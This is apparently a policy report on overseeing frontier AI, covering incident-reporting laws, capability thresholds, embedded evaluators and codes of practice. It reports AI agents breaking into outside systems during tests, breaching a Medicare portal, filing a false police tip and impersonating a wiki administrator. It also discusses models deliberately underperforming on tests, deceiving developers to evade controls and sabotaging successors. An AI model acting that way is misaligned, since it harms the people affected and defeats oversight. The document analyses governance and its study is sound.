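| Who receives the report | California's Office of Emergency Services | New York State, which is setting up an oversight office in its financial regulator | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
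| Can the recipient halt a model? | No | No | The Commission can restrict or withdraw it from the European market |

The state laws may not last, because Congress could override them. A draft federal bill from Anthropic that leaked in autumn 2026 would have overridden so much state law that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubted it was better than no bill (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

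Monitoring also depends on how the law defines an incident. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around safety controls can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. An agent's break-in to a government website that injured nobody might therefore not count. The AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly, including serious harm to property and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights.

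A narrow definition of a reportable incident spares the agency from reading about every malfunction, but it also excludes near misses, which are the most useful reports for preventing a catastrophe. Aviation regulators collect near-miss reports for this reason. If California's office hears about a loss of control only after someone is hurt, it cannot use earlier near misses to identify the danger.

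### How a test result becomes a trigger

A threshold links a measurement to a decision. To set one for cyberattacks, a regulator would choose the harm it wants to prevent, identify an ability that would make the harm much more likely, and find tasks that reveal the ability. It would then choose a score on those tasks that would trigger a consequence, such as a report, extra safeguards or a halt.

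The fullest evidence on what experts want from thresholds comes from a survey that Oxford's AI Governance Initiative helped to produce. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, distinguish four main types:

- A **training compute threshold** depends on the computing power used to train the model.
- A **capability threshold** depends on what the model can do and whether the safeguards are adequate.
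- A **red line** marks an ability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards.
- A **risk threshold** depends on the probability and severity of harm.

Under a capability threshold, a developer could release a model that can help design a virus if its safeguards reliably block such requests, but a red line against that ability would prohibit release even with those safeguards.

In autumn 2024, Schuett and colleagues invited 379 experts from government, business, universities and civil society to rate 98 statements, and 166 took part. The experts generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, that outsiders should be able to verify them, and that authorities should be able to enforce them. They also worried that companies might underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold. They disagreed about computing power, which is easy to measure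 but easy to game, but widely agreed that it should not be the only basis for judging a risk unacceptable.

Most participants thought a company should publicly disclose when a model crosses a threshold, but they did not agree on what else it should do. A regulator could therefore find broad expert support for a duty to report, but much less for any particular trigger. The survey may also overstate support for thresholds, because it included no question about whether they were a suitable tool. It took place almost two years before the escapes of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

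Random variation in test scores makes it harder to choose a trigger, the score at which a regulator acts. Suppose a regulator uses 50 hacking tasks and considers a model dangerous if it would succeed at half or more of all such tasks. A dangerous model has a true success rate of 55%, and a model below the threshold has a rate of 45%. If the trigger is 25 successes, the dangerous model will fall short by chance about one time in five. Lowering the trigger to 22 reduces that to about 4%, but raises the other model's chance of setting it off from 28% to about 60%. A regulator who thinks a missed danger is much worse than a false alarm should accept the lower trigger, particularly if the consequence is only a further test. False alarms do much more harm if the consequence is a year's halt.

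These figures are valid only if the score reflects what the model can do. They would be far too reassuring if the model recognised the test and performed worse on purpose. More tasks would reduce the random error but would not correct for this.

### Who judges the evidence

At present, the company that built a model usually decides whether it has crossed the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 assessed the danger that its models might automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

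The public and private versions of Anthropic's report gave readers different impressions of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator. If a safeguard takes effect at exactly two, a difference of 0.03 determines whether it applies, and here the company with the most to lose was doing the measuring. Anthropic can also change the thresholds. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated ones for both automated AI research and new biological and chemical weapons. An update may well improve a threshold, but a regulator would want to approve it before the next test.

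Outside reviewers can find faults in a company's evidence even when they accept its conclusion. Reviewing Anthropic's February 2026 report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. That evidence included a small survey of how staff used the model, in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion mainly because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported that the model could automate a key field of research.

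METR's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low in July. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

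This finding is worrying even though it supports Anthropic's conclusion. If the models are safe mainly because they are weak, that reassurance will not last as they improve, and the company may not notice when it no longer holds. The review itself was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither, which counts in the company's favour, but a public regulator would not need the company's permission to publish.

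### The terms for outside assessors

Embedded assessors work inside a company, so they can examine evidence directly instead of relying on what the company chose to report. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Anthropic said it wanted trusted outsiders to examine the safety evidence and report on it, because some of that evidence would help malicious actors or competitors if published. The team has six members, and Anthropic cannot veto their findings (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). However, it can demand the removal of some sensitive details, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

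In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators freely gave their overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is legitimate, since publishing a faster way to build AI could make the race worse, but the redactions also prevent other scientists from checking METR's reasoning. METR could at least disclose that redactions had affected its evidence, so readers know why some of it is missing.

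OpenAI's Sam Altman also promised employee-like access in September. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Their access is narrower than Altman's promise suggested. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its own access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Its staff, whom OpenAI must approve, have six weeks to examine the company's alignment tests. They take no payment from OpenAI, which reduces one conflict of interest. They can assess at least one model that only OpenAI's staff use, but they may not publish results about such models. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, while the public and regulators receive nothing about these internal models.

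Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert human control, including during internal use. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. The assessors cannot publish what an employee tells them in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

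NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports further criticism from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale. She said only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. Access to employees matters because they know about problems that nobody has written down. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments existed yet, that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they could ask to speak to staff it had not approved in advance. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, which OpenAI started voluntarily, but thinks it falls short of Altman's commitment.

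The harshest criticism concerns independence. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026) responds in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, close social ties to the industry, and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that some of those employees work in the same building as METR. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR's published criticisms of Anthropic suggest that these ties have not silenced it, but they do not resolve the problem of authority, because Anthropic could end the access of even a fully independent evaluator.

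### Late discoveries and late disclosures

Companies sometimes fail to notice incidents. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests, and found three break-ins to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts. Staff found the missing transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, and these contained a fourth break-in, from January. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Anthropic discovered the gap because it was preparing to share records with an outsider, which is a good argument for outside review even when the reviewer has no power.

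A reporting deadline that starts on discovery does not limit how long an incident can go undiscovered. A company that discovered a January incident on 1 August could report it on 16 August and still meet California's 15-day limit, more than six months after the incident. A law could shorten this delay by requiring developers to keep complete logs and search them regularly.

Two other cases show that the people affected may not learn of an incident for months. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, but the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police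 website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Neither case seems to have injured anyone, so SB 53 might not have required a report on either. Even if it had, the report would have gone to California's Office of Emergency Services, which would do little to help a government in Canberra secure a health database. Reporting laws should therefore also specify when a developer must tell the victim. In a third case, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki, and one of them impersonated its administrator. OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months before disclosing it, according to Moody (2026) on the website Techdirt. Such a delay is a failure at the second link in the chain, because the company has the information but does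 not share it with anyone outside.

### Watching harm and stopping it

Critics of monitoring can use these cases to argue that it records harm without preventing it. Australia's government heard about the breach three months late, and even a prompt report would have arrived after the agent had gained access. An incident report would be useless for a system that nobody could control once it existed. Monitoring can prevent such a disaster only if it detects warning signs during training and someone stops the work in time.

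The usual defence of monitoring is that every other measure needs the evidence it supplies. A ban on precursors to superintelligence requires someone to find out which models have them. States in a moratorium need to check on one another and to know when it is safe to resume, and people drafting a code of practice need to know which precautions work. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) strengthens this defence. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, thinks that companies' claims about loss of control are too vague for anyone to verify. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Companies could then copy one another's safety methods, independent scientists could help to write standards, and everyone could see which evaluators were good.

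The reply is convincing for dangers that give warning. The incidents of 2026 did limited damage, and governments and developers have learned from the investigations what to look for. The reply is weaker for a danger that might appear suddenly, because the most informative evidence could be the catastrophe itself. Developers also go on building more capable models while evidence is collected. A government that relies on this reply should therefore decide in advance which findings would lead it to do more than monitor, or it could go on gathering evidence indefinitely.

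Monitoring can stop a project only if someone other than the developer has the legal authority to order a halt. The monitor also needs access that the developer cannot withdraw, and both sides need to know beforehand what would trigger a halt. Bank supervisors are in this kind of position, since they can read a bank's records without its consent and the authority they work for can restrict its business. The European Commission comes closest to this for AI. It can demand information, evaluate a model and order its withdrawal from the European market, but it could not easily stop a training run in California.

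Monitoring led OpenAI to halt its frontier training in September 2026 because the company controlled every step, from measuring to acting on the results, and chose to stop. An outside assessor at OpenAI controls only the measuring and some of the judging. If Apollo's team found a model sabotaging its successor during internal use, the team could tell OpenAI and later publish what its agreement allowed, but OpenAI would decide whether to switch the model off.

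## Codes of good practice for the AI industry

Monitoring can reveal what a developer is doing, but a code of practice is still needed to set out what it should do. How much a code reduces the risk depends largely on what happens to a company that breaks it.

### How a code works

A trade association, a government or a group of independent experts can write a code. One of the newest codes is the ten Dumfries House Principles on "human-centred" AI. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that runs conferences on British-American relations, drafted them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had signed them by December 2026, about two months after negotiations began.

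The Dumfries House Principles are purely voluntary. A company might sign such a code to improve its reputation, to head off stricter laws, or to encourage its rivals to accept the same burdens. If it breaks its word, it risks little more than criticism or expulsion. A consumer regulator might treat a false public promise as deceptive, but a company can reduce that risk by wording the promise loosely.

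Companies use other codes to show that they comply with a law. The law sets a general duty, and the code describes one way to meet it. In Britain, for example, ignoring advice in the Highway Code is not in itself an offence, but a court can take this into account when deciding whether someone drove carelessly. A company that refuses to sign such a code must still obey the law and find another way to prove that it does.

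California's SB 53 requires each large developer to publish and follow a safety policy that it writes itself. A developer that breaks its own policy can be fined.

### The European Union's code

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is the most detailed code for frontier AI so far. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, and the Code explains how, which the Act mostly leaves open. Independent experts drafted the Code in four working groups, and the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes how they revised successive versions after a survey and workshops with developers. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the work on the safety and security chapter, which applies only to the most advanced models. Two other chapters cover transparency and copyright.

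The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than they would have if they proved compliance in other ways. Under the AI Act, the Commission must also take commitments made under the Code into account when it sets a fine. But the Code's safety chapter states that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

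By September 2026, 21 organisations had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not among the signatories.

### What the safety chapter asks of a developer

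A company training a new frontier model must start with a written framework for managing risk. The framework sets "trigger points" for quick tests during development, for example each time the computing used in training doubles. It also defines risk tiers and includes estimates of when the company's models will reach the next one. The company must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release. It gives an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

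Before releasing a model, the company carries out a full risk assessment. The risks it identifies must include loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. For each, it builds scenarios, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The signatories also accept a version of the precautionary principle, agreeing to consider where current trends are heading when the data do not yet allow a complete assessment. A company should therefore not dismiss a danger merely because its current model falls just short of posing it.

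The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must have defined its risk tiers in measurable terms, mainly by what a model can do, and it must leave a safety margin in case its tests understate the model's abilities or its safeguards fail. If the risk is too high, the company must withhold or restrict the model, add protections and repeat the assessment. These rules apply to development and internal use as well as release, so the Code, as written, can require a company to halt an experimental model.

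However, each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. Suppose two developers find that their models can guide a biology graduate through most of the steps towards making a dangerous virus. If one has set its limit at helping graduates and the other at helping people with no training, only the first must stop. Both have followed the Code, provided they can justify their limits to the AI Office.

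A company normally sends the AI Office a report on its model by the day of release. In it, the company must explain why it went ahead and what would change that decision. It must also include at least five random samples of the model's answers from each relevant test, so that officials can check whether the company's summary is fair. For its most capable models, the company must update the report at least every six months. It must also give outside evaluators free access to the released model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 working days.

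Samwald and colleagues also recommend that a senior manager who supports and monitors risk management should not also run research or products. A company must report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The limit is five days for a serious cyberattack, including one in which a model copies its own weights out of the company.

These duties are weakest for models that a company has not released. The full assessment is compulsory before release, but earlier in development the company can rely on quick automated tests unless the results give it reason to go further. If it never sells a model and only uses it to build others, the release report never falls due. The report on the next model it sells must describe how AI helped to develop that model, but by then the internal model may have been in use for months.

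### The Commission's first use of its powers

The European Commission's enforcement powers, which took effect on 2 August 2026, include ordering a company to reduce a risk (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, or €1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of €50 billion. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*).

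The AI Office's "first tool of choice" is technical discussion with developers, and it reserves formal powers for cases where discussion is not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. But it began using those powers quickly. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, and that it expected companies either to have signed the Code or to be meeting its three chapters another way.

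OpenAI and Anthropic have since become the first test cases, because their agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that both companies had volunteered documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December or January. As of 6 December, the Commission had only requested information and was studying the replies, and it had fined nobody under these rules.

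The two cases may show how far the Code reaches. Some lawyers think the AI Act's exemption for research puts testing beyond the Commission's power. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the lawyers are right, signatories face no fine under the Act for breaking their promise to manage risks during development. That would partly support Meta's complaint that the Code goes further than the law.

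Enforcement also depends on staff and information. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. According to the Chinese news outlet Yicai (2026), Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. This suggests that the office was relying on what OpenAI chose to tell the public. It does not prove that OpenAI broke the Code, since the five-day period starts when a company becomes aware of its model's involvement.

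### The Seoul commitments and the policies they produced

Many parts of the European code first appeared in voluntary promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety policy by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The policy had to define thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable without adequate protection. In the extreme case, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

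The 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared the policies of twelve of the 20 companies that had signed the Seoul commitments. The policies generally named dangerous abilities to test for, especially help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and linked these to stronger security and safeguards. They also covered when to test, who was responsible, and how the company would revise its policy. Two years earlier hardly any company had published such a policy, so the Seoul commitments at least helped to create a common vocabulary, which both the European code and SB 53 later used.

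The policies are less firm about stopping. OpenAI's policy of April 2025, for instance, allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Such a clause is understandable for a company competing with others, but if several companies adopt it, the least careful one can set the standard for the rest.

A breach of the Seoul commitments carries no formal penalty. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish the model's safety report until some weeks later, explaining that the first release was experimental. In August, 60 British politicians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its promises. Google maintained that it had kept them, and nobody had the authority to settle the dispute.

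### The Paris Call

The *Paris Call for AI Safety and Security* of 9 November 2026 has the same weakness. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as the first countries to sign. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The list remained open, and the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits Sakana AI of Japan, one of the ten companies.

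The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Google did sign the European code, which is far more demanding. Signing that code makes it easier for Google to comply with a law that binds it anyway, whereas the Paris Call offers little beyond good publicity.

Companies that signed the Paris declaration promise to disclose their models' known risks and to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which each company can judge for itself. They also agree to share warnings about serious incidents, but they promise only to explore whether a new mechanism for closer cooperation "would help". The declaration contains no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it is too weak.

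In a more definite promise, developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, "including during training and internal use". If a government appointed an inspector, they could check this by ordering a shutdown drill and timing it. The promise covers experimental AI, which many earlier pledges barely mentioned, but it does not oblige developers to use the mechanisms.

| | Seoul commitments (2024) | EU Code, safety chapter (2025) | Paris Call (2026) |
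|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16 at first, 20 later | 22, including xAI | 10 at first |
| Notable absentees | DeepSeek, Alibaba | Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba | Google, Meta |
| Who sets the risk limits | Each company | Each company, with reasons given to the AI Office | Nobody |
| Deadlines | February 2025 for a safety policy | Before release, then at fixed intervals and after incidents | None |
| Cost of a breach | Criticism | Fines or withdrawal of the model if the company has also broken the AI Act | Criticism |

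### Whether companies keep their promises

The most direct study of compliance covers an older set of promises, which companies made to the White House in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the eight commitments into detailed criteria and scores 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was just over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

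A company that secures its models well but doesn't disclose how would also score zero, so these figures probably understate what companies do. The promises are still flawed, because customers and regulators can't tell whether a company that discloses nothing has kept them. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies prove compliance in a form that others can verify.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve policies that followed the Seoul summit against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Nearly all of the policies set no numerical limit on the risk the company would tolerate and did not specify which abilities would make it pause development. The criteria are demanding for a field that is only a few years old, but companies could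 improve a great deal by copying one another, since a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* assesses companies' conduct as well as their documents. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, using public material and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five grades in the D range. No company scored above a D on preparing for existential risks. The institute campaigns for a halt, so a panel chosen by another organisation might have given higher grades. Such bias is less likely to explain the gap between the leaders and the rest, since the same panel graded them all.

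None of these studies measured whether companies' commitments made their models safer, and all predate enforcement of the European code. Evidence about the effects of such codes therefore has to come from older industries.

### What happened in the chemical industry

In December 1984 a leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded in 1989 by adopting Responsible Care, a programme that required members to follow a set of principles and management practices. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether this reduced pollution. They used official records of toxic emissions, weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was, and compared plants with others of similar size in the same line of business.

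Members improved more slowly than non-members, and companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join. King and Lenox attribute these results to the lack of explicit penalties, which lets a company benefit from the programme's reputation while leaving the expensive work to others. Heavy polluters gain the most from that reputation, so they have the strongest reason to join.

The programme did better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that it reduced the likelihood of an accident at members' plants by about two-thirds. A plausible reason for the difference is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If the same holds for AI, a voluntary code would work best against failures that hurt the developer at once, such as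 the theft of its model, and least well against harm that falls on strangers or builds up slowly.

The comparison with AI is imperfect. Inspectors can measure a chemical plant's emissions but have no equivalent way to measure how dangerous a model is, which makes it easier for AI companies to sign a code and do little. But there are only a few frontier developers and the press watches them closely, whereas a small chemical firm could free-ride unnoticed.

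### Broad principles or specific rules

The drafters of a code have to choose how precise to be. They can write a principle that states an aim, such as "test the model thoroughly for dangerous abilities", or a rule that specifies the action, such as "give the model ten attempts at each of these 50 tasks". Rules are easier to check, and a company knows when it has done enough. But a company can obey a rule and still defeat its purpose, for instance by testing a model that it has trained to do badly on those 50 tasks. A rule like this also goes out of date once models can solve every task. Under a principle, the company has to keep looking for better tests, though it can also argue that almost any test was thorough.

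Incident reporting shows the difference between a principle and a rule. The AI Act requires reports "without undue delay", a principle that lawyers could interpret differently. The Code replaces this with fixed deadlines of two, five, ten or 15 days. For security, it sets a goal and lists measures for meeting it, but a company may substitute others that work equally well. This suits a field where techniques change quickly, provided that somebody competent checks the substitutes.

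In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues recommend starting mainly with principles, because nobody yet knows the best way to make frontier models safe, and adding rules as good practice becomes clear. Their recommendation depends on regulators closely supervising how companies apply the principles and quickly building up the skill to do so. Without that supervision, a code of principles amounts to trusting the companies. An understaffed regulator may therefore do better with a few crude rules, such as fixed deadlines and compulsory outside tests, than with principles it cannot enforce.

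### The case for codes and the case against

Codes are quicker to write than laws. The AI Act took more than three years from proposal to law, while experts drafted the European Code between September 2024 and July 2025, though they finished two months after the legal deadline. Codes can also draw on people who know how laboratories work, and drafters can revise them without a vote in parliament. Parts of the Code stay current even without revision, because they require "state-of-the-art" methods, which improve over time. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in 2025 that the Code's safety chapter might shape expectations worldwide. That would matter most in countries with no AI law, where a company could apply the practices it already follows for Europe.

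The most common complaint about codes of practice is that their sanctions are weak. The usual remedy is to back the code with a law, as the EU has done, but other pressures can help. American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. It inspects its members' plants, its ratings affect their insurance, and it has the backing of a public regulator that can close a plant. Insurers and large customers could likewise demand that AI developers pass an outside check. This would have little effect on a secret military project or a company rich enough to go without insurance.

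Critics also object that companies write their own rules. Independent experts drafted the European code, which answers part of the objection, but the companies still choose their own limits on risk. The code's glossary defines "best practice" as what developers of the most advanced models accept as best, so if all of them neglected the same danger, neglecting it could count as best practice. A regulator could prevent this by setting a minimum standard for every company's policy and letting the companies decide how to meet it. The AI Office can already challenge a company's reasons for its limits, but it has not yet done so in public.

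A code can also give false reassurance. A hospital might skip its own tests of an AI tool because the developer has signed a respected code, or a parliament might postpone a law because the industry seems to be managing the problem. In that case a weak code could leave people less safe than no code. Defenders can reply that critics can measure companies against published promises, which is how the 2025 studies arrived at their low scores. That reply holds only where the promises are specific and someone outside the company can see the evidence. A hospital could use a signatory's test results to decide which checks to repeat, but it would learn almost nothing from a promise to support testing where appropriate.

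## Estimating what each measure would gain and cost

Each of the four measures has a version that passes the first tests of justification, so a government needs estimates to choose between them. A few estimates come from observation, often in other industries, but most come from surveys of experts or from economic models, where a single assumption can reverse the answer.

### Six criteria

The same six questions apply to every measure:

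1. How much of the risk would it remove if everyone obeyed it?
2. How likely are people to obey it?
3. Which benefits of AI would people lose, or get later?
4. What new risks would it create?
5. How easily could a government undo it?
6. How long would it take to have an effect?

Multiplying the risk a measure would remove by the chance that it is obeyed gives its expected reduction in risk. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe over five years is 10% if the government does nothing. A moratorium that would remove 80% of this risk, but that states have a 30% chance of obeying, lowers the risk by 10 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 2.4 percentage points. A code of practice that would remove 30% of the risk, with an 80% chance of being obeyed, also lowers it by 2.4 points. If the moratorium also added half a point of risk by letting the least careful developer take the lead, the code would reduce risk more.

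This sum treats obedience as all or nothing, which suits some measures better than others. A code on testing gives the public most of its benefit even if only nine developers out of ten follow it, but a halt in training achieves almost nothing if the tenth developer builds a system that nobody can control. The estimate for a ban or a moratorium should therefore use the chance that every capable developer obeys. If each of ten developers has a 95% chance of obeying, independently of the others, the chance that all ten obey is only about 60%.

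The baseline also needs care, because existing rules would still apply if a government adopted no new measure. When Saeri and colleagues asked experts about "business as usual" in late 2025, California's reporting law was not yet in force and the European Commission could not yet fine developers of general-purpose models. A government choosing now should count only what a measure would add to such rules.

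The same survey comes closest to estimating how much risk these measures would remove. Its experts thought that "pragmatic mitigations" would almost halve the chance of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities. But Saeri and colleagues described these mitigations in a single sentence, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different sets of policies. The experts also expected the largest risks to fall the most, perhaps because mitigation works best there, because work on those risks has already begun, or because high estimates have further to fall. The survey's design cannot separate these explanations, so nobody can credit the expected reduction to a particular measure.

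### What experts expect of particular measures

Other surveys asked about particular measures. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) asked 76 experts whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm. The table gives the range of agreement across the four risks.

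| Step by the developer | Experts who agreed it would reduce risk | Main measure it belongs to |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% | Monitoring |
| Assessing risk before release | 70–86% | Code of practice |
| Letting outsiders audit a model before release | 62–87% | Monitoring or code |
| Protecting whistleblowers | 66–75% | Monitoring |
| Halting at once when a model crosses a red line set by a third party | 51–78% | Monitoring with a trigger |

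At least 91% of the experts considered each of the 27 measures technically feasible. All of them are steps a developer can take, so the results are not direct evidence about an international moratorium or a ban on superintelligence. Only 7.9% of the sample, or six people, worked in industry. More importantly, the experts rated each measure on the assumption that the law requires it, companies carry it out well and competent regulators oversee it. The ratings therefore estimate only how much a measure would help if people obeyed it.

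*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, comes closer to addressing whether anyone would adopt these measures. It reports a Delphi study in which 24 experts based in the United States judged the desirability and feasibility of 11 categories of legal and policy measures, over three rounds in January and February 2025. The experts were unsure about most of the categories and became more sceptical about feasibility as the study went on. They considered incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards, the two most promising categories. They considered mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors the least promising.

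Outside audits did well in one study and mandatory audits did badly in the other, but the results are compatible. Audits could work very well under a competent regulator even if a law requiring them has little chance of passing in the United States. A government needs to judge both how well a measure would work and how likely it is to become law, but it should be careful with the second judgement. RAND's experts thought comprehensive federal action unlikely within five to ten years. That forecast can help a campaigner decide where to spend money, but it isn't a sensible reason for a member of Congress to vote against a bill, because it is partly a forecast of how Congress will vote. It also predates the escapes of 2026 and the calls for regulation from the heads of AI companies.

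Surveys of this kind go back to 2023, when Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, invited 92 experts to rate 50 practices for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks), and 51 responded. On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with each practice, and 98% agreed with risk assessments before release and with outside audits of models. People who worked at the companies agreed more strongly than academics did. The survey helped to establish which practices had support, but it is of little use in choosing between measures because respondents supported nearly all of them. Expert support also does not predict what companies do, given how poorly their own safety policies scored two years later.

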